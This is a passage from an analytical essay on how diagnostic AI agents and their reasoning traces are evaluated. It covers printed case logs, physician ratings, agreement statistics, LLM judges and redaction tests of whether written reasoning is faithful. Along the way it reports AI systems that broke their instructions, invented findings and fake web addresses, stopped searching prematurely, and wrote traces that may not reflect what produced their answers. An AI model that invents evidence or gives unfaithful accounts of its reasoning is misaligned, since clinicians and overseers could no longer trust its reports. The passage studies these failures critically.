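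If the log is accurate, the trace does establish which queries the agent ran, what came back and in what order. It does not establish that the leukaemia records changed the answer, because the agent might have listed leukaemia anyway on seeing the low platelets. A few reruns would help:

| Rerun | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The same case several times, unchanged | Whether the three-feature query is a habit or a chance draw |
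| The query without atrial fibrillation | Whether the heart rhythm helped to retrieve leukaemia patients |
| The query without thrombocytopenia | Whether leukaemia patients come back even without the one relevant clue |
| The same query with all leukaemia records removed from the database | Whether the agent names leukaemia without having seen them |
| A heavy drinker with the same three findings and no leukaemia | Whether the agent would diagnose leukaemia here too |

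These are perturbation tests, and a later section describes what researchers have found with them.

### A case with the queries in full

The supplement to the revised version contains another abridged case, with the agent's queries and parts of the records it retrieved. The case comes from RareArena and concerns a 58-year-old man. Over six months he had developed double vision, a drooping left eyelid, numb hands and feet, and weakness so severe that he could no longer walk on his own. He had protein in his urine and too much protein in his spinal fluid. A muscle biopsy showed inflammation, but also some "ragged red fibres", a sign of trouble in the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The reference diagnosis was systemic lupus erythematosus (lupus), a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues.

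The agent proceeded as follows:

1. It suspected an inflammatory muscle disease, an autoimmune disease or a mitochondrial one, and looked up all three. It found the mitochondrial explanation "particularly compelling".
2. It submitted a long list of mostly nerve and muscle symptoms. The printed matches had two inflammatory nerve diseases, a muscle inflammation, and eosinophilic granulomatosis with polyangiitis (EGPA), an inflammation of small blood vessels.
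3. It changed the query. The drooping eyelid and the muscle wasting went out, among other things. Protein in the urine, inflammatory muscle disease and EGPA came in. One of the printed matches was now a lupus patient.
4. It looked up lupus and dermatomyositis, a muscle inflammation with a rash, and searched the literature for links between such diseases and a drooping eyelid.
5. It answered with dermatomyositis, lupus and mitochondrial muscle disease, in that order. An ellipsis follows.

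The change of query is better supported than the one in the leukaemia case. The lupus patient's record shares three features with the new query: fatigue, protein in the urine and inflammatory muscle disease. The agent had just added two of these, and the man had both. However, it also added EGPA, which was the diagnosis of another patient whose record it had just read, not one of the man's findings. The instructions forbid disease names in these queries.

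The printed case breaks other rules too. The agent made two lookups instead of one, and it skipped the required reasoning between the last lookup and the literature search, and between the search and the answer. In training, the format gate would have given such a trajectory no reward. Perhaps the trained agent still broke its rules sometimes, or ran under different instructions here, or somebody edited the log beyond the marked cuts. Zheng and colleagues call it "an exact case", which makes the discrepancies harder to explain. If somebody edited the log, we can't rely on it even for the order of events.

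For a clinician, the most important gap is that the agent gave no reasoning before ranking dermatomyositis above lupus. Its own lookup had listed characteristic rashes for dermatomyositis, but the printed description of the patient includes no rash. It also includes no autoantibody test, which a doctor would want before diagnosing lupus. In the accuracy tables, this answer would count as a failure under top-1 accuracy and a success under top-5.

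A single case can still reveal behaviour that is invisible in averages. If the log is genuine, the agent sometimes copies a retrieved diagnosis into a symptom query, which nobody would have discovered from the accuracy figures. The log also shows a weak point, the unexplained ranking. Finally, it suggests that the agent's second query may often borrow from the diagnoses that the first one returned. Anyone with the complete set of trajectories could count how often this happens.

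The case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether retrieving a lupus record caused the agent to include lupus in its answer. The agent listed lupus after retrieving the record, but it had mentioned autoimmune diseases in its first paragraph, before it retrieved anything, so it might have listed lupus without the record.

### One success out of how many?

The value of a worked case to the reader depends heavily on how the developers picked it. Zheng and colleagues gave no selection rule for the leukaemia case. Developers understandably like to publish cases that went well, and even a weak system produces plenty of them. An agent that diagnoses only 10% of 500 patients correctly still has 50 successes to choose from.

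The lupus patient's case comes from RareArena, a difficult dataset. According to a table in the revised version, Deep-DxSearch ranks the correct disease first in 31.9% of RareArena cases and includes it among its five answers in 41.2%. In the other 58.8%, the correct disease isn't on the list. A case chosen because the list includes the correct disease can't show how the system reasons when the list omits it, which is when a doctor would most need a warning.

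Random selection would change this. Suppose someone draws *n* cases at random and finds no error in any of them. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is therefore the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

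The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and use 3/*n* as an upper 95% bound on the error rate:

| Randomly drawn cases, all without error | Upper bound by the rule | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (too few for the rule) | 95% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

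Even if the developers had picked their one successful case at random, the agent could be wrong 95% of the time. Reviewing thirty cases would take a physician a good deal of work, and even if all thirty were free of errors, the agent could still be wrong about one patient in ten. To show that a dangerous mistake happens less than once in a thousand patients, the developers would need about 3,000 cases without one.

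The rule also helps with checks that sound more conclusive than they are. Zheng and colleagues manually reviewed 25 RareArena cases and 50 Xinhua cases and found none that gave away the answer. With samples of this size, up to about 11% of the RareArena cases and 6% of the Xinhua cases could still give it away.

This calculation assumes that the cases were drawn at random and that the reviewer would recognize an error. If a developer picks 30 cases because they turned out well, the sample is certain to show no errors, so the calculation is meaningless.

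The ConfiDx language models, which were trained to explain their diagnoses, show how far a chosen case can be from the average. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the models on hospital notes and official diagnostic criteria to identify when a note contains too little evidence for a firm diagnosis and to explain what is missing. They included case studies "to demonstrate the superior explainability" of the trained models compared with models that lacked this training.

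In one of these cases, the patient's note points to acute liver failure but does not meet one criterion, that the patient has no history of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). An untrained model, LLaMA, gave the wrong diagnosis and a flawed explanation. ConfiDx named acute liver failure, gave three correct reasons, and added that the patient might instead have cirrhosis that had suddenly worsened. Zhou and colleagues wrote that ConfiDx could eliminate potential risks in clinical practice, since the two conditions need different treatment.

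On the test set of 4,874 notes, the trained models recognized uncertainty with an accuracy of 59 to 66%, but their explanations of it were only 21 to 25% accurate. For diseases absent from training, the explanations were 14 to 19% accurate. The claim of superiority is correct, because untrained models averaged 1.7%. But the printed case shows ConfiDx explaining uncertainty correctly, which it usually fails to do, and a reader who saw only that case would expect such explanations routinely.

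The test was also somewhat artificial. Zhou and colleagues made their incomplete notes by deleting evidence from complete ones, and trained the models on notes with the same kind of deletion. Real notes have gaps for other reasons, for example because nobody ordered a diagnostic test.

A comparison with medical experts on 200 notes is more informative than the case studies. The experts gave ConfiDx their diagnoses, received its output and could then reconsider. Their diagnostic accuracy hardly changed, but their recognition of uncertainty improved by 10.7% and their explanation of it by 26.3%. The experts' first diagnosis was wrong for 38 notes. ConfiDx disagreed with them on 28 of these and agreed on the other ten. One of those ten would have made a more instructive case study, since it would show how the model explains its output when it supports a doctor's mistake.

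### Does one trace predict the next?

A single worked case would show more about an agent if the agent handled all patients in much the same way. Before training, the model behind Deep-DxSearch came fairly close, using one sequence (lookup, match, search, diagnose) in 62.8% of common-disease cases and 40.1% of rare ones. Training raised the number of different sequences for common diseases from 22 to 37. Zheng and colleagues count this added variety as progress, and it may be, but it makes any one printed trajectory less representative of the others.

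Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, compared the written reasoning of five language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 demanding diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model diagnosed each case under three instructions, which gave 750 reasoning traces. One instruction asked only for a diagnosis, another told the model to argue against its preferred diagnosis, and the last prescribed a structured reflection. The models received the whole case at once and wrote their reasoning in one go, so they were not acting as agents.

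GPT-5.4 then converted every trace into a graph, a network of points and links. A point can be a finding or a candidate disease, and a link is a relation between two points stated in the trace. For example, if a model wrote that a patient's swollen lymph nodes count against one lung disease and support another, the graph has a link for each claim. The graphs averaged 47 points and 59 links. Patel, a physician, compared 30 of the graphs with the original traces and judged 98.4% of the links correct.

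Researchers who study medical expertise think that experienced doctors reuse mental templates. A cardiologist who sees chest pain goes through much the same findings and alternatives each time, and departs from the routine when something doesn't fit. If a language model did this, its graphs for two similar patients should resemble each other more than its graphs for two dissimilar ones. To find out, Patel sorted the cases into 20 clusters, by organ system and then by the similarity of their descriptions, and scored each pair of graphs between 0 and 1:

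$$S = 0.35\,M + 0.30\,D + 0.15\,F + 0.10\,Q + 0.10\,R$$

*D*, *F* and *Q* measure how far the two graphs share diagnoses, findings and descriptive terms such as "acute-onset". *M* compares the kinds of link in the two graphs, and *R* compares how large a share of the links serves to tell diagnoses apart. The results were these:

| Pair of graphs | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same trace, converted twice | 0.825 |
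| The same trace, converted by two different models | 0.593 |
| Two models on the same case, both correct | 0.488 |
| Two models on the same case, both wrong | 0.484 |
| One model on two similar cases | 0.475 |
| One model on two dissimilar cases | 0.472 |
| Graphs with randomly shuffled labels | 0.466 |

The models' reasoning was hardly more alike for similar patients than for dissimilar ones, and both levels of similarity were close to the value for shuffled labels. When two models both solved a case, their reasoning was no more alike than when both got it wrong. The structured reflection led the models to compare diagnoses more explicitly within a case but did not make their reasoning more consistent across cases. Patel warns that findings from an audit of one representative case may not apply to similar cases.

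I would be wrong to stop there, however, because the score is less sensitive to medical content than it looks.

*M* and *R*, which describe the form of a graph and are high for almost any pair, account for 89% of the average score. Shared findings and diagnoses contribute about 0.3%. The similar scores of 0.488 and 0.484 therefore show that the reasoning behind right and wrong answers has a similar form, but a difference in medical content could easily leave the scores almost unchanged.

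Patel also calculated the overlap in content alone, which was 0.0021 for similar cases and 0.0006 for dissimilar ones. The difference is statistically detectable but tiny. The overlap is low partly because of how it was measured, since even two conversions of the same trace overlapped by only 0.43. It may also be low because the journal publishes unusual cases, and two experts who worked through two odd neurological cases might also say little that applied to both. Without doctors' reasoning on the same cases, we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than doctors.

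The study also lacks the simplest comparison, between repeated runs of the same case. Fifty cases, five models and three instructions make exactly 750 combinations, so each model reasoned about each case only once per instruction. Because the models sampled their text at random, some of the variation between patients may be variation that would also appear if the same case were run again. The developer of a diagnostic agent could easily measure this by running the printed case twenty times and reporting how many runs took the same path and reached the same answer.

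### Choosing failures on purpose

Developers who select cases to study can learn more by choosing failures. For the revised version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues collected 216 cases in which Deep-DxSearch's five answers did not include the correct disease. Half involved common diseases and half rare ones. Three physicians from outside the project, with six to more than ten years of experience, judged the main cause of each failure.

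They could choose from twelve reasons in four groups. The case itself could be the problem, because it lacked detail, was atypical or had a debatable reference diagnosis. Retrieval could fail if the agent overlooked key features, got irrelevant records or searched a database that lacked the disease. The strategy could be poor, which includes premature closure, meaning that the agent settled on a diagnosis before it had enough evidence. Finally, the agent could reason badly from good evidence, by dismissing a valid finding, inventing something or failing to tell two diseases apart. These are the counts that Zheng and colleagues singled out, averaged over the three physicians:

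| Reason for the failure | Common diseases (of 108) | Rare diseases (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Debatable reference diagnosis | 40 | 15.3 |
| Premature closure | 24 | 31 |
| Overlooked key features | 20 | 15 |
| Failed to tell competing diseases apart | 12 | 18.7 |

Successful cases alone could not have produced this table. It suggests that an agent faced with a rare disease often stops too early, so a doctor can be suspicious of a short trajectory in an unusual patient. The penalty for match actions may have taught the agent to stop searching. The developers could test this by retraining it without the penalty and checking whether premature closure becomes less common.

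In 37% of the common-disease failures, the physicians thought the reference diagnosis was debatable, so some of the errors counted in the accuracy tables may have been reasonable diagnoses. In the revised version's table, the agent misses the reference disease in 42 to 58% of common-disease cases, depending on the source. If the 108 failures are typical, roughly 15 to 22% of all common-disease test cases count as failures and have a debatable reference diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues' data check found the disease label accurate in 148 of 150 cases, but a label can match the record and still be a questionable diagnosis.

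Adding all of these cases to the agent's score would be too generous. The physicians examined only failures, but the reference diagnoses for some successes are probably debatable too, so the agent may have earned credit for matching a doubtful diagnosis.

Premature closure needs a similar comparison. The physicians knew that all 216 answers had missed the reference diagnosis, and knowing this can easily make an investigation look as if it ended too soon. If they had also read a random sample of successful trajectories, without knowing which trajectories had succeeded, they might have found that the agent stops just as early when it is right. Stopping early would then be a poor warning sign, and the 31 rare-disease failures would need another explanation.

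## What do ratings of the reasoning establish?

Developers more often ask physicians to rate an agent's reasoning than to classify its failures, and the percentages they publish tend to be high. Zheng and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both did this. So did Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, who built DeepRare, an agent that ranks possible rare diseases from a patient's symptoms and genetic data. The physicians answered a different question each time, so the percentages are not comparable:

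| Agent | Raters and sample | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-DxSearch, single steps | 3 physicians, 942 steps from 110 cases | Whether the step is a factual error, redundant, valid or helpful | 99.3% of reasoning steps valid or helpful |
| Deep-DxSearch, whole trajectories | 3 physicians, the same 110 cases | Freedom from invented findings, from 1 to 4 | 66.7% free of hallucination |
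| DeepRare | 10 physicians, 180 cases, three raters per case | Whether each reference is reliable and directly relevant to the system's diagnosis | 95.4% of references |
| TrustMed-RL | 2 physicians, 200 trajectories with a correct diagnosis | Grounding in the evidence, from 1 to 5 | 83.0% scored 4 or 5 |

### Sound steps in flawed trajectories

In the step ratings for Deep-DxSearch, "redundant" meant correct but unnecessary, "valid" meant logical and grounded, and "helpful" meant that the step was a key reference. The 99.3% applies only to the passages in which the agent reasons, and it combines the 34.9% that physicians rated helpful with the 64.4% they rated only valid. A remark that a low platelet count has many causes would probably be rated valid, even though it would not bring a doctor closer to a diagnosis.

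When physicians judged the same 110 cases as wholes, they found 66.7% of the trajectories free of hallucination, which here means invented findings. This looks hard to reconcile with 99.3%, but some difference is inevitable because one bad step spoils a trajectory. The average case had 942/110 ≈ 8.6 steps. If each step independently had a 0.7% chance of containing an error, the share of clean trajectories would be

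$$0.993^{8.6} \approx 0.94$$

So the accumulation of errors explains only a small part of the gap. About 4.6% of the steps would have to contain something invented to bring the share of clean trajectories down to 66.7%.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the rating questions. An invented detail anywhere in the trajectory, including the agent's search queries, counts against it, and the agent's instructions encourage it to add symptoms that the patient may not have. The step labels are also coarse. A physician who has to choose one label for a good paragraph with a small slip may well choose "valid", but a trajectory gets the top mark only if it is "completely faithful to case description". The trajectory figure is more useful to a doctor who intends to rely on the trace.

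The step ratings are also weak evidence of whether the diagnosis is right, because each step can be a sensible response to the one before it and the agent can still reach the wrong disease. In the paper's accuracy tests, the agent's first diagnosis is wrong for roughly half of the patients. A clinician selected the 110 rated cases, so they may have been easier than average. But if they were at all typical, the physicians approved nearly every reasoning passage in dozens of trajectories that ended in a wrong first diagnosis. The case files included the reference diagnosis, so the physicians were not unaware of the mistakes.

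### References and inferences

The 95.4% expert agreement that Zhao and colleagues reported for DeepRare's reasoning chains is the average share of references per case that physicians judged accurate. The physicians saw the patient's information, the system's diagnoses and a list of references. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis the system had reached. Zhao and colleagues wrote in their abstract that this agreement confirmed the chains' validity and traceability, but the ratings did not cover any inference from the references to the diagnosis.

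By this definition, a sound article about lupus is an accurate reference for a patient whom DeepRare has wrongly diagnosed with lupus. Physicians must often have accepted such references. Working from symptoms alone, DeepRare ranks the correct disease first in 57.2% of cases on average across the datasets, and the reference score could hardly have reached 95.4% if physicians had consistently rejected articles about the wrong disease. They may have rejected some, since Zhao and colleagues mention references that were irrelevant because the diagnosis was wrong. The other inaccurate references were web addresses that DeepRare had made up.

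A second review in the same paper shows where the reasoning fails. Three rare-disease specialists classified 200 randomly chosen cases in which the correct disease was not among the system's five answers:

| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight in an otherwise logical argument | 82 |
| Confused the disease with one that has nearly the same symptoms | 77 |
| Named a different but medically related disease | 31 |
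| Reasoned from a false statement | 5 |
| Misused the retrieved evidence | 5 |

In some of the 82 weighting errors, DeepRare gave too much weight to a positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many diseases and in some healthy people, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which points to far fewer diseases. A doctor who checked the references in such a case might find nothing wrong. The 95.4% is good evidence that DeepRare's sources are real and on topic. But only 5 of the 200 failures are explained by misused evidence, so checking the sources would prevent few wrong diagnoses.

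### What happens when raters see only correct diagnoses

The two senior physicians who rated TrustMed-RL's trajectories saw only correct diagnoses, so the 62.9% of cases that the agent gets wrong had no chance of entering the sample. Suppose physicians would give a high grounding score to a share *x* of these. The probability that a trajectory with a high score has the right diagnosis is then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{high score}) = \frac{0.371 \times 0.83}{0.371 \times 0.83 + 0.629\,x}$$

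Nobody has measured *x*, and the result depends heavily on it:

| High scores among wrong diagnoses (*x*) | High scores among all trajectories | Chance that a high-scoring trajectory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 83% | 37% |
| 40% | 56% | 55% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 10% | 37% | 83% |

If wrong diagnoses come with reasoning that looks just as well grounded as the reasoning behind correct ones, a high score doesn't change the doctor's estimate from 37%. If only a tenth of wrong diagnoses do, the same score is a strong reason for confidence. The published 83.0% is compatible with every row of the table. Zhan and colleagues could fill this gap with little extra work by having the same physicians rate 200 incorrect trajectories, mixed with the correct ones, without telling them which were which.

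The physicians' ratings do show that an agent can reach a correct diagnosis through weak reasoning. The physicians scored the interpretation of findings at 4 or 5 in 79.0% of the trajectories and the use and revision of evidence at 4 or 5 in 72.0%. Only 67.0% scored at least 4 on both of these and on grounding. A senior physician therefore had some reservation about the agent's reasoning in a third of the cases that the accuracy table counts as successes.

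### Can raters agree without sharing a judgement?

Ratings are more credible if another physician would give the same ones. Zheng and colleagues measured how much their three physicians agreed when rating whole trajectories. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as positive and scores of 1 and 2 as negative. Positive percent agreement ranged from 95.5% for the relevance of the reference information to 99.7% for hallucination, which they interpreted as a strong consensus.

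Raters who approve of almost everything will produce such figures even if they share no judgement at all. Imagine two physicians who never read the trajectories and each approve 95% of them at random. Both approve 0.95² = 90.25% of the trajectories and both reject 0.05² = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p<sub>o</sub>*, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, *p<sub>e</sub>*:

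$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement. For the two physicians who don't read, *p<sub>o</sub>* and *p<sub>e</sub>* are both 0.905 and kappa is 0.

Positive percent agreement makes the physicians' agreement look even stronger, because it is the share of one rater's approvals that the other also approves and excludes the trajectories that both reject. Two physicians who each approved 95% of trajectories at random would score about 95% on it, or about 99.7% if they each approved 99.7%. The physicians in the study no doubt read the trajectories, but these agreement figures would be much the same if they had not.

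Consider two physicians who each reject 2 of the 110 trajectories:

| Trajectories that both reject | Positive percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 99.1% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 98.1% | −0.02 |

In the bottom row, the physicians disagree about every problem that either of them found, but their positive agreement is still 98.1%. Zheng and colleagues reported no chance-corrected statistic, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

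Kappa is also a weak measure here because the physicians rejected so few trajectories. The ratings of just two trajectories can move it from −0.02 to 1.00, so a low value would not prove that the physicians were careless. A better test would include many more bad trajectories, such as ones with known wrong diagnoses or deliberately planted errors, and report how often each physician rejected them.

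Merging scores of 3 and 4 also removed useful information. A third of the trajectories fell short of the top score for hallucination, but the agreement figure can't show whether the physicians agreed on which ones.

### High marks for an incomplete investigation

An agent can also get good ratings because the rubric does not cover what it did badly. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 language models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases that a haematologist had invented for the study. Each case ran through an outpatient visit, a hospital work-up and a final round in which chromosome and gene results became available. At each turn, a model could request one piece of information or stop and give its diagnosis, the alternatives and a treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored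 68.1% across these tasks, and the average was 56.3%.

The models requested an average of 7.5 items in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the last. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where some asked for one or two items and then answered. They therefore missed many of the genetic results on which the choice of treatment depends. Of all requests, 17.2% were invalid and 15.2% were for results that were not yet available. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69.

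Seventeen of the models produced full reasoning traces, which Braitsch and colleagues scored with an adapted version of R-IDEA. Medical educators developed this rubric for the notes that doctors in training write when they admit a patient. It awards up to ten points, and the man with chest pain can illustrate how:

| Part | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | A 58-year-old smoker with two hours of pressing chest pain and a normal first ECG |
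| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Heart attack first, then a blood clot in the lung, then indigestion |
| Explanation | 0–2 | A blocked artery would explain the pressing pain, and an early ECG can be normal |
| Alternatives | 0–2 | Normal breathing and oxygen make a clot in the lung less likely |

This note might earn most of R-IDEA's ten points before anyone has ordered a troponin test. R-IDEA measures how well a clinical note records the reasoning, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) observe in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. This is reasonable to measure for doctors, and trained raters can do it fairly consistently. In the original validation, the raters' intraclass correlation was 0.84, so most of the variation in scores came from differences between the notes rather than between the raters. Nobody has yet established the same for text written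 by language models.

The models' traces scored 8.22 on average, and 91.1% of them reached 6, the threshold for high-quality reasoning. The explanations received 90.8% of the available points, but the summaries received only 76.9%. Most models' scores rose slightly from the first round to the last, while the traces grew longer and the requests became fewer. Over the same rounds, the share of fully correct diagnoses among all 32 models fell from 48.7% to 41.6%. Part of that fall reflects a stricter standard, because the last round required the exact cancer subtype. Completely wrong diagnoses also became rarer. But a model that hasn't requested the chromosome results can't reliably name a subtype that depends on them, even if it explains the rest well.

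In Braitsch and colleagues' results, models with higher average R-IDEA scores for their reasoning tended to be more accurate. They write in their abstract that the reasoning scores "decorrelated from accuracy", but the correlation between average score and overall accuracy was 0.56 across the 17 models. With so few models, the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8. There were also clear exceptions, such as GPT-OSS 120B, which averaged 8.90 for its reasoning but had an accuracy of 56.4%, below the median.

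This correlation may help a hospital choose between models, but it gives little guidance to a doctor who has one model's trace for one patient. The doctor needs to know whether that model's higher-scoring traces come with correct diagnoses more often. A model could score 9 on every trace, whether its diagnosis was right or wrong, and its average could still fit the overall trend. The correlation Braitsch and colleagues report compares model averages, but with 1,008 scored traces they could also calculate it within each model.

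Braitsch and colleagues also looked for errors in the traces, such as fixing on a first impression or inventing a finding, and identified at least one in 8.8% of them. The most common was search satisficing, which means stopping the search after finding one plausible explanation. The figure is low partly because they didn't count incomplete work-ups, missed findings or wrong diagnoses, which other parts of the study covered, and because they judged each trace against the information the model had at the time. A trace could therefore be rated free of errors even if the model never asked for the decisive test.

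### Language models as judges

Claude Opus 4.6 assigned all the R-IDEA scores and error labels in that study, and one researcher checked a random sample of 50. Two of the three highest averages went to other Claude models, which may have deserved them or may have written in a style that the judge favours. Braitsch and colleagues tested their accuracy scores more thoroughly. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini voted on each answer, and their verdicts on 1,007 items agreed with the haematologist's at a weighted kappa of 0.80, but no such figure is reported for the reasoning scores. Kappa matters because raw agreement can be much higher. In an audit of 21 judge models that Jiang and colleagues describe, the gap was 33 to 41 percentage points. The audit also found that a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be strongly biased by the order in which the answers appear. Zheng and colleagues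 had two language models score Deep-DxSearch's reasoning and averaged three runs of each, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove any such bias. Correlation with expert scores, another common check, can also mislead because a judge that always gives one point too many correlates perfectly with the experts.

### What ratings catch, and what they cannot reach

Despite these problems, ratings can expose dangerous reasoning that accuracy scores miss. A model may name the right disease but recommend a drug that would harm that patient, and only someone who reads the answer will notice. How well ratings catch such errors depends on what the rubric emphasises. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians wrote 184 criteria for five difficult scenarios and weighted them by importance. The models met 80 to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42% of those essential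 to safety, so an unweighted total would have made them look much safer than they were.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, try to build this lesson into the scoring. Before anyone sees the model's answer, the case writers list which actions and omissions would be dangerous. An answer with any of these gets a separate safety flag, which high scores elsewhere cannot cancel. The rubric also scores the search for information separately from the use of it. A model that fails to request something essential can get at most 2 out of 5 for information seeking, even if its summary of the known facts is excellent. In the case of the man with chest pain, the agent would lose points for the missing troponin test. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters can apply the rubric consistently.

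A score from even a well-tested rubric is a judgement of expressed reasoning, meaning the reasoning visible in one response to one case. It is not direct evidence of the process inside the model. Rubrics from medical education are based on the assumption that a trainee's note sincerely reflects the trainee's thinking, and that assumption needs testing when the rubrics are applied to a language model.

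Ratings of a written trace cannot show which evidence the agent used, even when the raters are careful and the criteria are well worded. An agent that takes its diagnosis from the referral letter can write exactly the same trace as one that uses the troponin level, and even the best physician would have to give both traces the same score.

A physician can check whether a text is faithful to a patient's record or a guideline, but checking whether it is faithful to what happened inside the model requires perturbation tests. Researchers sometimes blur this distinction by using the word "faithful" for something that readers can judge. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *MedGuideX* that physicians preferred their model's explanations for their faithfulness, among other qualities. Under the Deep-DxSearch rubric, only text that is faithful to the case description can receive the top mark.

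## Does the written reasoning produce the diagnosis?

Reading a reasoning trace can't settle whether it produced the diagnosis, but an experimenter can change something and run the model again. Most tests of faithfulness make one of four changes. For the man with chest pain and a high troponin level, they would look like this:

| Change | Example | What to expect if the trace is faithful |
|---|---|---|
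| Remove a step | Delete the sentence about troponin from the trace and let the model continue | The answer changes, at least in some cases |
| Corrupt a step | Make the trace say that the troponin level is normal | The answer moves away from a heart attack |
| Change a clinical fact | Replace the high level in the record with a normal one | The new trace takes account of the normal level |
| Plant a hint | Add a note that the referring doctor suspects indigestion | If the answer switches to indigestion, the trace mentions the note |

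Researchers can remove or corrupt a step in the written reasoning to test whether the text affects the answer, or plant a hint and, if it affects the answer, check whether the text mentions it. A trace can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, an agent's diagnosis might depend both on its written argument about troponin and on a referral letter that it never mentions.

### Redacting the evidence

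Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They drew 100 questions at random from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model chose an answer and gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a short quotation copied from the question. The experimenters then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "redacted" and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed, and averaged the share of causal steps over the *N* questions:

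$$\text{causal density} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{causal steps in question } i}{\text{all steps in question } i}$$

They also calculated a damage rate (the share of redactions that turned a correct answer wrong) and a rescue rate (the share that turned a wrong answer correct).

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
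| Accuracy after a redaction | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Causal density | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Damage rate (questions first answered correctly) | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Rescue rate (questions first answered wrongly) | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Removing reasoning steps harmed answers two to five times as often as it improved them, which is why accuracy fell for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues concluded that it improved answers more often than it harmed them, because the rescue rates are higher than the damage rates. Jiang and colleagues describe the two as about equally frequent. But the damage rate is a share of the right answers, while the rescue rate is a share of the wrong ones. ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so with one redaction per question it would lose about 0.05 × 92 ≈ 4.6 correct answers and gain about 0.31 × 8 ≈ 2.5. The same calculation gives 9.5 lost and 2.0 gained for Claude,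 and 8.0 lost and 2.4 gained for Gemini.

The high rescue rates are also weak evidence that the written reasoning has no effect on the diagnosis. A model that answers a question wrongly often has low confidence in its answer, and might give a different one if run again on the same question. Rerunning the unaltered questions would show how much of the rescue rate comes from this variation.

The low causal density is harder to dismiss, since about nine in ten redactions did not change the answer. However, the experimenters redacted words in the question and had the model write new reasoning, so they tested whether the quoted evidence was necessary for the answer, not whether the original reasoning text affected the answer.

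Redacted evidence often remained elsewhere in the text. In the paper's printed example, a baby with silver hair and repeated infections has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. One redaction removed the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still described his several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information.

### When either of two findings is enough

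The same problem arises when the evidence consists of two different findings. Suppose the man's ECG shows the typical pattern of a heart attack this time, and his troponin level is high as well. An imaginary agent calculates the probability *p* of a heart attack from a simple formula:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2 + 3x + 3y$$

Here *x* is 1 if the agent sees the abnormal ECG and 0 if not, and *y* is defined the same way for the troponin level. The agent diagnoses a heart attack if *p* is above 50% and indigestion otherwise.

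| ECG | Troponin | Probability of a heart attack | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 98% | Heart attack |
| Redacted | Visible | 73% | Heart attack |
| Visible | Redacted | 73% | Heart attack |
| Redacted | Redacted | 12% | Indigestion |

The diagnosis changes only if both findings are redacted. Redacting either one alone has no effect, so the causal density is zero, even though the formula uses both findings equally and a trace that cited both would describe it accurately. Good diagnoses often have this structure because doctors look for independent findings that agree. A low causal density could therefore mean either that the stated evidence is irrelevant or that there is more of it than the diagnosis needs.

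Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that redacting single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence, and Jiang and colleagues note that it can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Redacting every combination of five steps would take 31 runs per question instead of five. Recording the model's probabilities would take less computation where the developer makes them available. In the example, the drop from 98% to 73% shows that each finding contributes to the diagnosis, although the diagnosis stays the same.

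Redundancy also exists inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model calculating the square root of 144. The model may simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, carry out a procedure for square roots and recognise similar problems from its training. If an experimenter blocks one of these routes, another can take over. So when removing a step makes no difference, this shows only that the model can manage without it. The model may have used the step in the original run and taken another route when it was missing. Barez and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they consider such a step irrelevant and count it against the explanation. Determining whether the model originally used the step requires measuring its internal activity.

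### Hints that change the answer

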